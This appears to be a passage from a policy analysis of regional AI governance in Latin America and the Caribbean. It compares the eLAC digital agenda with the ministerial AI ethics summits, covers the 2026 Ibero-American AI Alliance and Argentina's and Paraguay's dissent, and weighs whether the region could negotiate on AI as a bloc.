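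Much of the Caribbean is missing from both the meetings and the data. eLAC does more to include it than the summits do, with a working group on the Caribbean, a Caribbean programme in the training school and reserved seats among the Presiding Officers. But the baseline for eLAC2026's 5G coverage target averages eight countries, none of them in the English-speaking Caribbean, and the figure for advanced digital skills includes only one, Jamaica. The summits' first roadmap has no product specifically for the Caribbean. Guyana, Suriname and Curaçao did join Colombia's separate summit in Cartagena (MinTIC, 2024), so some Caribbean governments are willing to attend a ministerial meeting on AI.

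Advanced general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, get the least coverage. eLAC2026 does not mention them by name, although objective 10 briefly mentions "ensuring model security". In the summits' first roadmap, governments discussed generative AI as a challenge for regulators and large language models as heavy users of electricity and computing power. But none of the eleven products is about testing such models before public bodies adopt them, reporting serious incidents or deciding what to require of their developers. Apart from the work on disinformation, the 2026–2027 outputs in the OECD's summary do not fill that gap. Most of the region's governments will be buying these models from abroad, so a shared set of questions for suppliers would be an inexpensive first step that serves both ECLAC's idea of sovereignty and UNESCO's idea of ethics.

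## Can the region speak with one voice on AI?

Speaking with "one voice" could mean that the region's governments hold the same principles on AI, defend the same position in a negotiation, or let one body speak for them. They have largely agreed on principles through both processes. It is unclear whether either process has produced a joint position for a particular negotiation, and neither has a body with the authority to speak for all 33 governments.

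### Shared principles

The 2023 Santiago AI declaration lists principles such as privacy, non-discrimination, human oversight and accountability, most of them from the UNESCO Recommendation. The content of Objective 10 of eLAC2026 is much the same. The two texts do not conflict, and many governments have signed both.

The two texts differ slightly in emphasis. The *Declaración de Santiago* describes states as the natural regulators of AI and discusses regulating it *ex ante*, before it does harm, while leaving room for innovation. Objective 10 puts more emphasis on rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology. If negotiators were discussing mandatory tests for AI models before release, a government in favour could cite the declaration and a sceptical one could cite objective 10.

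Agreement is also easy at this level. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo, Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, told the 2023 summit that 193 countries had approved the Recommendation. Sharing its principles therefore does not set the region apart. Ministers took a more distinctive position when they complained that developing countries had been absent or poorly represented in the global governance of technology. They also wanted the region's people to be more than suppliers of raw data and low-value manual annotation. A regional position could start from these two points, but it would need wording that a delegate could propose.

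### Common positions in negotiations

In October 2023, Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said it would be historic for the region to enter the UN talks on AI governance as a bloc. This was unlikely because the UN was due to present its proposal by December, and ministers asked Chile to convene a meeting of the new working group in the first half of 2024. Their declaration went no further than saying that countries could benefit from "coordinated positions" on AI.

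CAF's executive president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, also spoke of a bloc at that summit, but in a more modest sense. He said CAF would support the process so that the region could act as a bloc in defining AI policies, while recognising that countries differ in digital maturity. A development bank can help with that, for example by advising a ministry on its national strategy, but it can do much less about a diplomatic disagreement between two members.

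ECLAC's undated article *eLAC* calls the eLAC agenda "the primary space" in which the region's countries build a shared vision of digital technology for development. It also says it is critical for the region to develop common positions on AI and amplify its voice in global debates. The article does not mention the ethics summits. The agenda's breadth and age support ECLAC's claim, and ministers have been renewing it for 21 years. The claim is weaker on AI ethics, for which governments have held three dedicated summits and now have a permanent working group.

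At the São Paulo conference in December 2026, ECLAC's Marco Llinás Vargas called for Latin America to speak "with one voice" in international forums on AI, despite its ideological differences. The account in 24 Horas includes no proposal for who would speak or what should happen when a government disagrees.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an obvious place for the region to speak with one voice. Governments agreed to start this UN forum in the Global Digital Compact. It is unclear whether the region's governments have made a joint statement there. Globethics aimed its 2026 position paper at the Dialogue, but the organisations behind the paper cannot make commitments on behalf of any government.

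### Who could speak for the region?

At the 2023 summit, governments planned an intergovernmental council on AI for Latin America and the Caribbean. A working group led by Chile was meant to prepare it, and each country agreed to name a contact. Governments were considering asking for two years of support, but neither UNESCO nor CAF promised this in the declaration.

It is unclear whether governments ever set up the council, but they probably did not. In June 2026 they made the working group permanent, which they would have had little reason to do if a council had taken over its work.

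Even a working council might not have spoken for the region. Its stated purpose was to strengthen the region's capacities on AI under the UNESCO Recommendation, and ministers did not give it the power to negotiate or speak for them. They could have added that power when they drew up its rules, but any government wary of a regional spokesperson could have objected then.

eLAC's Presiding Officers do have the power, under the rules in eLAC2026, to represent the agenda in other forums after consulting all the members. This is the clearest authority of its kind in either process, but it is narrow. A delegate could explain objective 10 to a UN meeting, but could not accept a new clause on testing AI models that the region's ministers had never discussed.

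The rules also require the officers to consult members but not to get their consent, and don't specify what happens if a member objects. The officers would be unwise to go ahead despite an objection, because governments send their own delegations to the UN and the one that objected could contradict the eLAC representative in the same meeting.

The summits' permanent working group has a mandate to coordinate with other networks, but not to speak for its members. The supporting organisations could not speak for the region either, because UNESCO is a global agency, ECLAC's members include the United States and several European countries, and CAF's shareholders include Spain and Portugal.

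### The Ibero-American AI Alliance

In November 2026, two governments objected to a form of AI cooperation that required very little of them. The Ibero-American community consists of 22 countries in Latin America and the Iberian Peninsula. Its digital ministers launched an Ibero-American Artificial Intelligence Alliance on 3 November, the day before the community's summit of heads of state and government opened in Madrid. The ministers approved the alliance by broad consensus, but Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from it, according to La Prensa's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026).

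The Alliance has three lines of work, which Europa Press' *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de IA* (2026) describes.

- A shared data space will support AI systems of public interest. It will be federated, so each country decides what it shares and on what terms.
- Members will work together on language models that handle Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages better. They will build on existing projects, such as Spain's ALIA, Portugal's AMALIA, Chile's Latam GPT and Brazil's SoberanIA.
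- They will match existing computing capacity with the researchers, public bodies and companies that need it, without having to build new regional infrastructure.

Approving the Alliance did not make a country a member. Governments can join after the summit if they contribute money or something in kind. Voluntary contributions go up to €500,000 a year, according to ABC Color's *Iberoamérica crea una alianza para impulsar una inteligencia artificial propia* (2026). If that is the limit for each country, the 20 supporters could raise at most €10 million a year, which could pay for useful work on language data but not for much computing.

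The heads of state and government backed the Alliance in their declaration on 5 November, but Argentina and Paraguay again did not support it, as Europa Press' *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026) reports. Three of the 20 supporting countries are European (Spain, Portugal and Andorra), so the Alliance has the support of 17 of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. The English-speaking Caribbean is outside the Ibero-American community. Spain and Portugal would also have to reconcile any negotiating position with their European Union obligations. The Alliance may produce good joint projects, but it is poorly suited to represent the region.

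### Why did Argentina and Paraguay stand aside?

None of these reports gives either government's reasons. Cost is an unlikely explanation, since either government could have allowed the Alliance to go ahead without joining it. They seem to have objected to endorsing the text at all.

Argentina's objections went well beyond AI. At the same summit it dissociated itself from a charter on academic mobility, a charter on care and a paragraph rejecting coercion between states. It had also declined to sign the Delhi Declaration on AI (Ruocco, 2026, *La encrucijada digital de la Argentina*). These refusals look more like a general reluctance to join multilateral texts than an objection to a shared data space.

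Argentina had taken a different position in 2023. It signed the Santiago AI declaration in October, and a month later it was one of 12 countries that committed to bringing their AI policies and rules closer together, according to La Moncloa's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI* (2023). Javier Milei became president that December, so the change of government is the most likely explanation for the shift.

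Paraguay is harder to explain because Santiago Peña was already president when it, too, signed the Santiago AI declaration, and he still was in November 2026. At the Madrid summit, Paraguay also stood aside from the paragraph on coercion and said it interprets the language on gender equality in line with its constitution. Yet in September 2026 its Chamber of Deputies had hosted a regional meeting at which 35 countries approved guidelines on ethical and inclusive AI, according to La Nación's *Resolución de Asunción* (2026). This suggests that AI ethics as such is not taboo in Paraguayan politics, but it is only weak evidence about the government, since a legislature does not set foreign policy.

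The Santo Domingo and São Paulo texts would help settle the question, since it is unclear whether Argentina and Paraguay joined either one or entered reservations. Not every country in the region approved eLAC2028, and short news reports often omit reservations. If both governments approved eLAC2028 a month after standing aside in Madrid, they probably objected to the Ibero-American package, and eLAC would be a promising place to work out a common position. If they stayed out of both texts, Llinás Vargas's "one voice" would not include at least two countries from the start.

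### CELAC and the problem of dissent

The Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC), the region's general political forum, is in principle the natural spokesperson because it includes all 33 countries and no outside members. It is unclear what CELAC has done on AI, but its recent difficulties show how hard it would be to speak for all of them.

At CELAC's summit in Tegucigalpa in April 2025, the Honduran president could not get every member to approve the final declaration and announced "sufficient consensus" instead. Argentina and Paraguay immediately rejected this. El Cronista's *Argentina acusó a la CELAC de quebrar sus reglas* reports that Argentina then put on record that the declaration had no validity and was not an official CELAC document. A joint statement on AI passed in the same way would be of little use in a negotiation, because other countries could point out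 that some CELAC members had rejected it.

The Ibero-American summit in Cuenca, Ecuador, had faced a similar problem in November 2024. Eighteen of the 19 delegations present supported a text covering subjects including gender equality, climate change and the US embargo on Cuba, but Argentina refused. Ecuador's foreign minister said there was a declaration "in the framework of the summit" but not of the summit itself, according to OnCuba News' *Argentina coloca la nota discordante en el coro iberoamericano de naciones*.

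Two years later in Madrid, governments handled dissent better. They adopted one declaration and let countries dissociate themselves from particular points, much as Cuba had done with a paragraph of the Cartagena declaration on AI. In *La cumbre del relanzamiento iberoamericano* (2026), Domènec Ruiz Devesa, a researcher at the Barcelona think tank CIDOB, counts the return to a consensus declaration as a success, but notes that Brazil and Mexico did not attend at the highest level and that many of the measures have yet to be carried out. Andrés Allamand, the Ibero-American secretary general, called the dissociations "absolutely normal". He also told Moreno Mena (2026), in *Entrevista con Andrés Allamand, secretario general iberoamericano*, that ideological differences do not contaminate cooperation.

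Allamand is probably right about joint projects, since Chile and Brazil can share language data whether or not Argentina takes part. Negotiations are different because a bloc's main advantage is the number of countries behind it, and every dissociation reduces that number. Even then, naming 20 countries that support a position seems much more useful than claiming to speak for all 33 when some of them dispute it.

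### One process or two?

Small ministries would gain the most from a merger. Between June and December 2026, the region had the ethics summit in Santo Domingo, the meeting in Asunción, a digital government meeting in Santo Domingo, the ministerial meeting in Madrid and the eLAC conference in São Paulo. A country with three or four digital policy officials cannot prepare properly for all of these. A single process would also mean fewer overlapping studies and guides, and outsiders would have one text to read and one chair to contact.

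But combining the two processes would remove only one meeting from that list, and it would not create a mandate to represent anyone. Governments would still have to agree on what their representative could say. A merged agenda would also give them more to object to. In Cuenca, any text on technology would have been caught up in a dispute about gender, climate and Cuba, and the same could happen to a computing project in a text that also covers racism and gender. The two secretariats could avoid much of the duplication more cheaply by sharing work plans and holding meetings back to back.

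The first argument for keeping two processes is that they have different resources. eLAC has the telecoms and digital ministries and ECLAC's data, while the summits have UNESCO's expertise on ethics and CAF's money. UNESCO and CAF gave technical and financial support to the first summit, and they might be less willing to pay for meetings where ECLAC is the secretariat. Supporters of a merger can fairly reply that UNESCO doesn't need a separate ministerial declaration to contribute its expertise. It could lead an ethics group within eLAC, whose rules already allow working groups and observers. The funding is harder to replace, since neither process has a published budget that a merged one could take over.

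Having two processes also gives governments another way to reach agreement when one is blocked. eLAC's ministers adopted eLAC2026 in Santiago a week before the Cuenca summit ended without an agreed declaration, so a technical meeting can succeed while a political one is failing. But this helps only when the obstacle is unrelated to AI, such as a dispute with the host or over a paragraph on another subject. Many of the same governments take part in both processes, and a government that dislikes AI regulation can object in both. It could also sign whichever text commits it to less and present that as its contribution to regional cooperation.

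Keeping both eLAC and the summits seems better for now than merging them. A merger would risk the summits' funding and still leave open who speaks for the region. A procedure for the next UN negotiation would be more useful. Brazil, which chairs eLAC, and the Dominican Republic, which chairs the summits' working group, could draft a page of specific wording, send it to all 33 governments and present it with the names of those that agree. This would require no council or new treaty, and Argentina and Paraguay could stay out without blocking anyone else. If 25 governments signed a specific clause on, say, what AI developers must tell the countries that buy their models, they would probably have more influence than 33 governments repeating a general principle.
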